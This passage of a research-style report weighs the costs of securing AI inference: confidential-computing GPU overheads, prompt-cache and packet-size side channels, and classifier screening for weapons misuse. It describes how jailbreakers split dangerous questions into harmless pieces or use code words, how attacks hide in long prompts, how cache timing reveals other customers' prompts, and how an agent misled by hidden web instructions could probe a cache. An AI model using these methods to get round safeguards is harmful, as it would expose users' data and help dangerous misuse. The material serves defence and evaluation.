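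*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, measured chat on a protected H100 in Microsoft's cloud. Averaged over batch sizes, protection reduced the requests handled per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion weights and by 0.3% for one with 32 billion. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the larger model's latency rose by less than 1%. Checking the attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, enough for a customer to notice. The demonstration still required trust in Microsoft, because the virtual machine ran closed-source code that the researchers couldn't inspect.

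Biderman and colleagues saw much larger losses with batches of 32 or more, which they consider unusual for interactive chat. That may be true of a small private service, but a large provider fills its batches with chats from many customers. Chrapek and colleagues, by contrast, found that losses shrank as batch size grew. Differences in serving software could explain the conflicting results.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found the biggest effect on an H100. They had one GPU serve three small models in turn, unloading one and loading another whenever the work changed. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means protection reduced it by 31–41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the protected system finished about 50% of requests on time and the unprotected one about 70%.

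| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Who ran or funded it | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | 8 to 70 billion weights; samples of real chats | Phala Network and others; grants from io.net and IOG Foundation | Mostly under 7%, at most 8.9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama-type inference at various batch and input sizes | Academic researchers | 4–8% |
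| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 on Azure | 3 and 32 billion weights; 256 tokens in, 48 out | Stanford researchers | 22% and 0.3% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, swapped in and out | University of Murcia and IBM Research; Spanish and EU public funds | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B at fixed request rates | Mozilla Anonym | 15.0% and 17.5% |
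| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | Confidential.ai | 1.5% and about 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | Nvidia, which sells the hardware | 1.0–7.5% |

### Why the same protection costs 1% or 40%

The calculation inside the accelerator runs at normal speed, so the slowdown depends mainly on how much data crosses the accelerator's boundary. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes, while a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes. At 4 gigabytes per second, the prompt crosses in a millionth of a second and the model takes four seconds. In normal serving, the weights stay in the accelerator's memory for days, and only text and commands cross. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues confirmed that the slowdown came from loading, since a model processed requests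 equally fast in both modes once it was in place.

Suppose a two-terabyte frontier model is spread over sixteen chips, each of which loads its 125 gigabytes at the same time. Asad and Grunseid measured loading speeds of 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without, so loading would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The extra time would reduce the machines' output by less than 0.01% if they restart once a week, but by nearly 6% if they switch models every ten minutes. The delay matters little for a service with one popular model per machine, but it might be prohibitive for one that offers hundreds of rarely used models.

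The KV cache can cause the same problem. Some providers move caches out of GPU memory to make room, then bring them back when a customer continues a conversation. A one-gigabyte cache would take about 0.3 seconds to return with protection, compared with 0.02 seconds without it. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping caches on the GPU, which leaves less room for other customers' requests.

Many small commands are expensive as well, even though they contain very little data. On a B200, sending one command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. The popular serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands for every decode step of a model with 9 billion weights, so the added time was

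185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per step

With eight requests in the batch, each step had taken only 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. In a mode that sends every command separately, it fell by almost half. The same delay reduces throughput less when steps are longer. In the earlier invented example, a batch of forty takes 40 milliseconds per step. If the provider has promised that speed, an extra 2.2 milliseconds forces it to cut the batch to 35, and throughput drops from 1,000 tokens a second to about 880.

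Software can remove most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and replaying it with one instruction. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown per step from 141% to 4%.

Asad and Grunseid measured another large loss on a single GPU, which had a different cause. After each step, the processor reads back the token the model has just produced, and the GPU normally starts the next step in the meantime. With protection on, the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, waited for the encrypted copy to finish, so the GPU sat idle between steps and throughput fell by 34–39%. A patch that gives the copying to a separate worker solved this. A model with 72 billion weights then lost about 1% of its throughput in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

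This patch was not yet standard in the main serving programs when Asad and Grunseid wrote. Some of the losses in other studies, perhaps including those of Wang and colleagues, may therefore come from software that a provider can fix. A figure for the performance loss from confidential computing is also of little use without the exact version of the serving software.

### Models split across several accelerators

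When a model runs on several GPUs, the main remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10–18% and roughly quadrupled the delay for small messages. The effect is largest during prefill, when the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once. During decode, they exchange far less data and spend most of their time waiting for memory anyway.

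The length of the answer therefore matters a great deal. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell as answers got longer:

| Length of answer | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These figures come from single runs and can be off by about two percentage points. Repeated runs of the last setting gave 2.8% and 3.6%, which the larger table reports as "about 3%". The headline result therefore describes a service that writes long answers to short prompts. Summarising a contract involves a long prompt and a short answer. In a less optimised setup with 8,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, MiniMax lost 12.6% on four GPUs and Qwen3.5-397B lost 8.3% on eight.

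How a provider divides the model among GPUs also affects the loss. GPUs that share the work on every layer must exchange results at every layer, and longer prompts make this worse. MiniMax ran this way, and its loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts went from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With Qwen3.5-397B, each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. MiniMax lost half as much on four GPUs as on eight and still produced 94% as many tokens, which suggests that eight were too many for this model.

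Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but its test of Qwen3.5-397B reached that level in only two of fourteen settings. The average loss was 4.9% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192. These results are still good and close to those of Asad and Grunseid, although Confidential.ai, like Nvidia, presumably has a commercial interest in low figures. Nvidia doesn't say how many GPUs the model used. It lists time to first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the results, which is unfortunate because Asad and Grunseid found most of the slowdown in prefill.

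Each test ran on a single server. A frontier model may need more than one, since Anthropic spreads each of its models over tens of chips or more. When GPU protection is on, Nvidia's direct connection between a GPU and the network stops working. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU, passing through slow encrypted buffers at both ends. Some providers run prefill and decode on separate servers and send the whole KV cache between them, so this would slow them the most. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but did not measure it.

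Newer hardware may avoid some of the slowdown by connecting more chips inside one protected system. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-native performance" for its Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends the protection to a whole rack. A protected rack would hold much larger models than an eight-GPU server can, but the performance claim is the vendor's marketing, not a benchmark result.

### Where companies use it

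Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing, but the GPU versions in these benchmarks were small. According to Wang and colleagues, Google Cloud's option for protected H100s requires a machine type with a single GPU. One GPU is enough for a model with 30 billion weights but far too small for one with a trillion.

AI developers have begun to use the technology for private inference. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues told Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about their attack because, they say, these companies publicly rely on the technology for that purpose. Being on this list doesn't show which models a company protects or how much of its traffic passes through enclaves. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design and does not report that Claude runs this way.

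The Blackwell results make Brundage's early-2025 doubts about production-size models outdated, at least for models of up to about 400 billion weights on one server. A provider running a trillion-weight model on several servers would have to measure the overhead itself.

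## Keeping customers' traffic separate and unreadable to eavesdroppers

Confidential computing hides customers' text from the people who run the machines, but it doesn't close two leaks that come from making the service fast. People can exploit both without access to the machines. Caching lets other customers learn something from how soon a reply starts, and anyone watching the network can learn something from the size and timing of encrypted packets. Providers know how to close the cache leak, but doing so can take a lot of computing power. The fixes for the packet leak add little overhead but only partly work.

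### What a quick reply gives away

The cache leak comes from prefix caching, in which the server reuses its stored KV cache when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a small model on an older Nvidia chip with a prompt of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds when the results were cached. If all customers share one cache, someone who guesses a text, sends it and gets a quick reply can conclude that another customer sent it recently.

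Guessing free text this way is hopeless on current versions of the serving program vLLM, which by default reuses only whole blocks of 16 tokens. But business prompts are often templates in which only a name or an account number changes. Addagada points out that checking each guess at such a value takes a single request, whatever the block size. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and fades when the service is busy because queueing hides it. The difference should therefore be clear for a frontier model with long prompts at quiet times.

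### Audits of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Stanford researchers tested 17 commercial services for prompt caching by comparing reply times for repeated and fresh prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results. Most now reuse a prompt only within the account or organisation that sent it.

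*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) retested three providers in November and December 2025, using one model on each. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept different accounts' caches separate when Fahey called them directly. The sharing reappeared when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that offers many companies' models and by default sends its users' requests under its own account. Groq's usage reports then showed cache hits for every test prompt that a different OpenRouter user had sent first. Reply times revealed the sharing at Fireworks, and it appeared in 4.8% of requests to OpenAI. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys.

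In Groq's case, the time differences were too noisy to prove anything, but the service told each user how many tokens came from the cache. A provider that wants to conceal cache hits must therefore hide them in the usage report and the bill as well as in response times.

### Separate caches

A server finds stored results by a key computed from each block of text. To separate customers, it mixes a secret value, called a salt, that differs for each customer into the key of the first block. Each later key depends on the one before it, so two customers who send identical text get different keys and never reuse each other's results. Computing the salt takes almost no time, but the server has to process the same text again for each customer.

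The salt can belong to an organisation or to a single user. Organisation-wide caches are the norm on commercial services, and they work well if everyone in the organisation is allowed to see everyone else's prompts. That condition fails for resellers, as Fahey found, and for a thief with a stolen key. It may also fail for AI agents, which can read a web page with hidden malicious instructions and then probe the cache for the company's other prompts. Per-user caches solve the problem with resellers if the reseller tells the provider which user sent each request.

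### Sharing some text, or hiding the speed-up

Selective sharing is meant to keep sensitive text private while letting customers share the rest. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeKV, which treats every new cache entry as private. In the background, it checks for personal information with pattern rules, then a small model, and then the main model for the hardest cases. Entries that pass become available to everyone, but SafeKV withdraws them if it detects the repeated access typical of probing. CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, records who created each entry and restricts further reuse once several users have shared it in a suspicious way, regardless of what the text means.

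Pennas and colleagues found in tests that both systems leave about 3–4% of prompts unprotected, and they recommend full isolation where security has to be absolute. SafeKV missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveal something private without containing a name or a number.

Addagada proposes a simpler division that keeps a common preamble, such as an application's standard instructions, in the shared cache and applies the salt only from the point where customers' text starts to differ. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the time saved by sharing for a 2,000-token preamble and 119 private tokens, and 63% with a preamble of 1,500 tokens. These figures are extrapolations, and Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. Someone must also decide where the private text begins.

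Another approach shares everything but delays the reply to a cache hit until it looks like a miss. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, found that on a single machine, a hit lets every request waiting behind it start sooner, so the timing of those requests can reveal the hit even if its own reply is delayed. Random delays hid the hit reasonably well only when they were about ten times as long as the time saved. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other.

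The same two researchers were more optimistic about large services. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) tested whether one request could detect another's long prompt on small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Detection from neighbouring requests scored at most 0.037, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. If customers can't see each other's load, delaying only the request that hits the cache may be enough to hide the hit. Their system estimates when the reply would have been ready without the hit and holds it until then. It kept about 98% of the throughput of full sharing, but this was measured on clusters of up to eight GPUs running a model with 8 billion weights.

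When a provider hides cache hits, the customer gets neither the faster reply nor the discount for cached text, because either would reveal the hit, while the provider still saves the computing time. *Mirage* (2026) spares ordinary customers most of the delay by slowing replies only when it detects signs of probing. It then holds them for about as long as the slowest 3% of uncached requests take.

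| Arrangement | Who might still learn from a hit | Measured cost compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One cache per organisation | Colleagues, a reseller's other customers, a thief with the key | 5.5% and 19.8% less throughput on two artificial workloads (Sun and Xiao) |
| One cache per user | Anyone using the same login | Time to first token up 2–39% on two Llama 2 models, and 50% and 118% on two much larger models (Chu and colleagues) |
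| Selective sharing | Other customers, for the prompts that the checks miss | Time to first token up 12% and 34% on the same larger models (Chu and colleagues); 5–10% worse than full sharing on average (Pennas and colleagues) |
| Shared cache with delayed replies | Other customers, if they can see each other's load | About 2% less throughput; up to 0.25 s added to the 90th-percentile time to first token (Sun and Xiao) |

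### How much reuse isolation destroys

The effect of separating caches varies so much because it depends on whose text a customer would have reused. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied real traffic at Alibaba's cloud from December 2024 and February 2025. An unlimited cache could have supplied 62% of the blocks for consumer services and 54% for business customers, and almost all of those hits came from the same user's earlier requests. Per-user caches would therefore lose very few hits on such traffic.

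Chu and colleagues found much more overlap between users in public datasets, ranging from 9% of the text in one collection of chats to 63% in a set of standard tasks. The overall hit rate doesn't show how much of the overlap is between users. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) gives similar potential hit rates for a document-search benchmark (71%) and a collection of chats (74%), but the benchmark gets most of its hits from other sessions, while the chats mostly reuse their own history.

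The Alibaba traffic is the better guide to an ordinary service, because several of the tests in the table used workloads built to contain overlap. But it is nearly two years old, and coding agents that send the same long instructions for every user could have increased the overlap since then. A business that puts one long document in front of all its users' questions would lose a lot if each user had a separate cache, but nothing if the whole organisation shared one.

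A hypothetical example puts a price on lost hits. Suppose processing a cached prompt costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, and *h* is the share of prompts that hit the cache. The average cost, as a fraction of the uncached cost, is

0.1*h* + (1 − *h*)

At a hit rate of 80%, the average prompt cost is 0.28. If isolation cuts the hit rate to 60%, that cost rises to 0.46, an increase of 64%. The total bill grows by a smaller percentage because caching doesn't affect the cost of writing answers. If answers cost as much as prompts before isolation, the total rises from 0.56 to 0.74, an increase of 32%. On traffic like Alibaba's, isolation might cut the hit rate only from 62% to 60%, which would raise the average prompt cost by 4%.

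The one-tenth figure is close to real prices, though not necessarily to real costs. Fahey reports that OpenAI and Google take 90% off the price of cached tokens for their recent models. With such pricing, customers automatically bear the loss, because whenever isolation prevents a cache hit, they pay full price for tokens that would have been discounted.

### What packet sizes reveal

An eavesdropper doesn't need an account to exploit the packet leak. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each packet or the time between packets. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record both.

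In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to identify a topic. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by memorising the wording.

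The main score combines the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly with the share of target conversations the classifier found. A perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models, but only 82–84% on Google's Gemini models and 71–78% on Amazon's Nova models. Google sends tokens in large groups, which probably reduces the leak, but one of the Nova models sent them one at a time and still leaked relatively little.

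McDonald and Bar Or also projected how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is much weaker evidence than the test scores, because a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate of one in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the target conversations might get about thirteen false alarms for each correct one. However, an eavesdropper with more data might do better, since accuracy kept improving as the researchers collected more. The researchers also didn't use longer conversations, which may leak more.

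Later research has found more that an eavesdropper can infer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark that identified which model was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and another method that could usually identify which AI agent had produced the traffic. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes a leak from speculative decoding, in which a service drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model checks them together. The number of tokens that pass the check varies with the text, and so does the size of each burst of traffic. In tests with 50 possible questions, observers identified the right one more than 75% of the time when the model's answers varied little.

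### Padding, grouping and dummy traffic

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and several never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and then Microsoft's Azure added a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral did something similar. This padding hides each token's length but not its arrival time.

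The paper measures three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that was both very exposed and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5%, 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2%, 94.8% | Text appears later and in bursts |
| Dummy packets | 98.1%, 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

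Grouping worked far better on most of the other models in that test. Microsoft says Azure's padding lowers the risk enough that it no longer considers the attack practical. That is plausible when the target topic is rare, but Microsoft is judging its own product, and the paper concedes that better attacks could change the conclusion. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) argues that defences have to reshape the whole pattern of sizes, timing and bursts, because attackers combine these signals. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would come closest to doing this, but it would add traffic and slow replies.

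None of these measures needs much accelerator time. Suppose each token travels in a 200-byte message, so a 500-token answer takes 100 kilobytes. Tripling that with dummy packets would add 200 gigabytes per million answers, which would cost $10 at a hypothetical five cents per gigabyte. The same answers would bring in $5,000 at $10 per million tokens, so the extra traffic would cost 0.2% of revenue.

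Customers notice grouping more. At 40 milliseconds per token, sending tokens in groups of five delays the first words by 160 milliseconds, and new text arrives five times a second instead of twenty-five, though the whole answer finishes no later. Turning streaming off hides the rhythm completely, but the customer in the earlier example would wait about 20 seconds to see any text, and an eavesdropper could still see the total length.

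Padding can also weaken the limit on outgoing data if the provider adds it inside the capped network. For a fleet producing a million tokens a second, an average of 16 random bytes per token adds 128 megabits per second, four times the volume of the actual text. A cap high enough to allow that would let a thief send the weights out faster, and encrypted pieces of the weights look just like random padding. The provider should therefore add padding and dummy packets at the outer gateway, after the text has left the capped network.

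### Dedicated machines

A provider can give a customer its own group of machines, so that customer's requests don share a cache, queue or chip memory with anyone else's. This also protects against leaks that a separate cache doesn't address, such as the one in *SparLeak* (2026), which arises on shared GPUs when a model saves work by attending to only some of the earlier text. Dedicated machines don't help against eavesdroppers, because the answers still cross the same networks and need the same padding. The customer's own employees also still share a cache unless the customer separates them.

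Dedicated machines cost more per token when their batches aren't full. In the earlier invented example, a group of chips produces 1,000 tokens a second with forty requests in progress and 400 with ten. A customer who averages ten requests at a time uses 2.5 times as much machine time per token on dedicated machines as on a full shared group. If those requests come only during an eight-hour working day and the machines sit idle the rest of the time, the customer uses 7.5 times as much. A customer large enough to keep forty requests running around the clock would cost no more to serve on dedicated machines than on shared ones.

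Small customers can't reduce the cost of dedicated hardware by renting a small machine, because a frontier model may need tens of chips to run. Each dedicated group of chips also holds another full copy of the model's weights, which the provider has to protect.

The tests of commercial services in *Isonomy* weaken the case for paying this much for dedicated machines solely to prevent timing leaks between customers, at least on the small models Sun and Xiao tried. Separate caches already stop the known cache leak for far less. Dedicated machines make more sense for a customer who worries about undiscovered flaws or has enough traffic to use the machines fully.

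## Screening requests and answers for dangerous use

The controls described so far keep outsiders away from the weights and from other customers' text, but they don't stop someone from opening an ordinary account and asking the model to help build a weapon. Screening requests and answers limits what such customers can get from the model, though it can't limit the use of a stolen copy.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to the American radio station WDBO, and some attempted research that could have led to biological weapons.

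Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get around the training. The main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. Making a biological weapon takes many difficult steps, so a person without expertise needs reliable answers to a long series of questions. Anthropic's ASL-3 screening therefore isn't designed to block single facts that anyone can look up. It uses classifiers, which are smaller models or probes on the main model, to flag or block dangerous requests and answers.

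### Where a check can go

An input classifier reads the prompt. If the main model starts only after the classifier finishes, time to first token rises by the classifier's running time. The provider can avoid most of that delay by running the classifier during prefill, but this wastes some computation whenever the classifier blocks a prompt.

An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold.

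The provider can't take back text that has reached the customer, so it has to choose whether to check text before or after sending it. At the speed in the earlier example, holding each group of ten tokens until a classifier has checked it delays the first words by more than a third of a second. Sending text immediately avoids this delay, but the customer may read ten or more tokens of a dangerous answer before the provider stops it.

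Sharma and colleagues cut off the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts where their classifier would have stopped them. In 1.17% of the attempts, the customer would already have seen harmful information. Faults in the software around a classifier can also let text through. During one test, such a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

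Classifiers that check prompts and answers separately can miss a link between the two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a computer program, and had the model reassemble them. Others told the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one trick and to 32% with another. An exchange classifier counters these attacks by reading each part of the answer together with the prompt.

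A probe screens a conversation without running a second model. As the main model processes each token, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how dangerous the conversation looks. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

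One odd token can produce a misleading score, so the software keeps a running average, *s*:

new *s* = *a* × (latest score) + (1 − *a*) × (old *s*)

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the average reaches 4. If a single token scores 6 after a run of zeros, the average rises to 3 and then falls as more zeros follow. If the next token also scores 6, the average rises to 4.5 and sets off the alarm.

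A two-stage design runs a cheap check on everything and sends only suspicious conversations to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a share *p* of conversations needs both, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

Cunningham and colleagues first screened all traffic with a small classifier, which passed about 10% of it to a larger one that cost about three times as much to run. On average, screening therefore cost about 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This cut the average to about 5.5%, an eighth of the earlier figure. The reduction matches the saving they report.

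| Design | Where it can add delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Before the first token | Misses questions split into harmless pieces |
| Output classifier | During the stream, if text waits for the check | Misses answers in code words |
| Exchange classifier | Before the first token and during the stream | Expensive if a capable model reads everything |
| Probe | Almost nowhere | Reads one model's activations, so each new model needs its own |
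| Two stages | Only in suspicious conversations | The expensive check never sees what the cheap one misses |

A two-stage design delays few customers. If the second, more compute-intensive check takes half a second and the provider holds the text until it finishes, about one conversation in eighteen is delayed by the full half second, and the average delay across all conversations is less than 30 milliseconds.

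### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trained its classifiers using a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. A language model generated dangerous and harmless conversations from the list, and the classifiers learned to tell them apart.

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that put safety far ahead of convenience. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service.

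A later version used smaller classifiers and a list that covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The human attackers never tried this version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says this increase was not statistically significant.

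The same version added 23.7% to the cost of inference, based on list prices rather than measured throughput. Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's public prices to a sample of 1,000 conversations, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. If the main model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the classifiers cost 80 cents per million tokens they read, the average conversation costs 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, an increase of about 24%. Nearly all of the classifiers' cost comes from reading the prompt a second time. Prices include profit margins, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many extra machines a provider would need.

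When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it used classifiers of this type on Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. It described the extra computation as "moderate" and gave no number.

### The cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

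| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older safeguard's cost, not the main model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That is plausible, since 3.5% of the older safeguard's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%, although the 23.7% was for a different model. The percentage also depends on the guarded model's running cost. The same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of a model that was a fifth as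 expensive to run.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The classifiers ran on real traffic in "shadow" mode, recording what they would have refused without blocking it. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison uses the 0.38 points from the small 2025 sample. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for separate classifiers. The final system also refuses slightly more than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so part of the saving came from making the service slightly worse for customers. Some of these refusals were presumably correct.

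### How much the attack tests prove

In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is therefore probably harder to break than the separate classifiers, but the test can't show whether it is harder to break than the exchange classifier, where attackers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts.

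Paid volunteers may also be less capable than the attackers the system needs to stop. The volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Automated tools for attacking classifiers have improved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that an automated system attacked three generations of the company's biological-weapons classifiers, using eight questions from bounty programmes held between April and September 2026. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Thousands of hours of human testing are therefore weak evidence of how long a classifier would hold out against someone with a strong AI system. Anthropic can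 use its own system to find weaknesses first, but fixing each one requires more training and testing, and the 1% figure does not include that cost.

### Comparable figures from Google and OpenAI

Google has published the closest equivalent, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They note that using a model as capable as the main one to check every conversation could double the cost. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model used as a classifier. The best combination used a probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. If a full check would double the bill, a check at a fiftieth of the cost would add 2%, close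 to Anthropic's figure.

The errors show why a probe is hard to use on its own:

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's selected probe | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
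| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a few dangerous sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead looks for the most suspicious ten-token stretch. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

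Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of 100 short attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Refusing every flagged prompt would block about 77 harmless prompts for each attack stopped. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack.

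The findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but these numbers come from test data, not the live service. The research covers only prompts, while Anthropic's system also screens answers.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology, and only conversations about biology go to a second, more expensive check. The cost therefore depends on how many customers ask about biology, even for harmless reasons. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for this system's overhead.

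### Who gets the false alarms

Refusal rates differ widely between customers, even when the average is 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. A biotechnology company may therefore see false alarms regularly even if a law firm never sees one.

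AI agents are especially exposed to refusals because one task can involve hundreds of requests. If an agent makes 200 requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about one task in ten will have at least one request refused. For a company whose work triggers refusals ten times as often, the share rises to almost two in three. Stopping an answer partway through also wastes the computation already spent on it, and the customer may well reword the request and try again.

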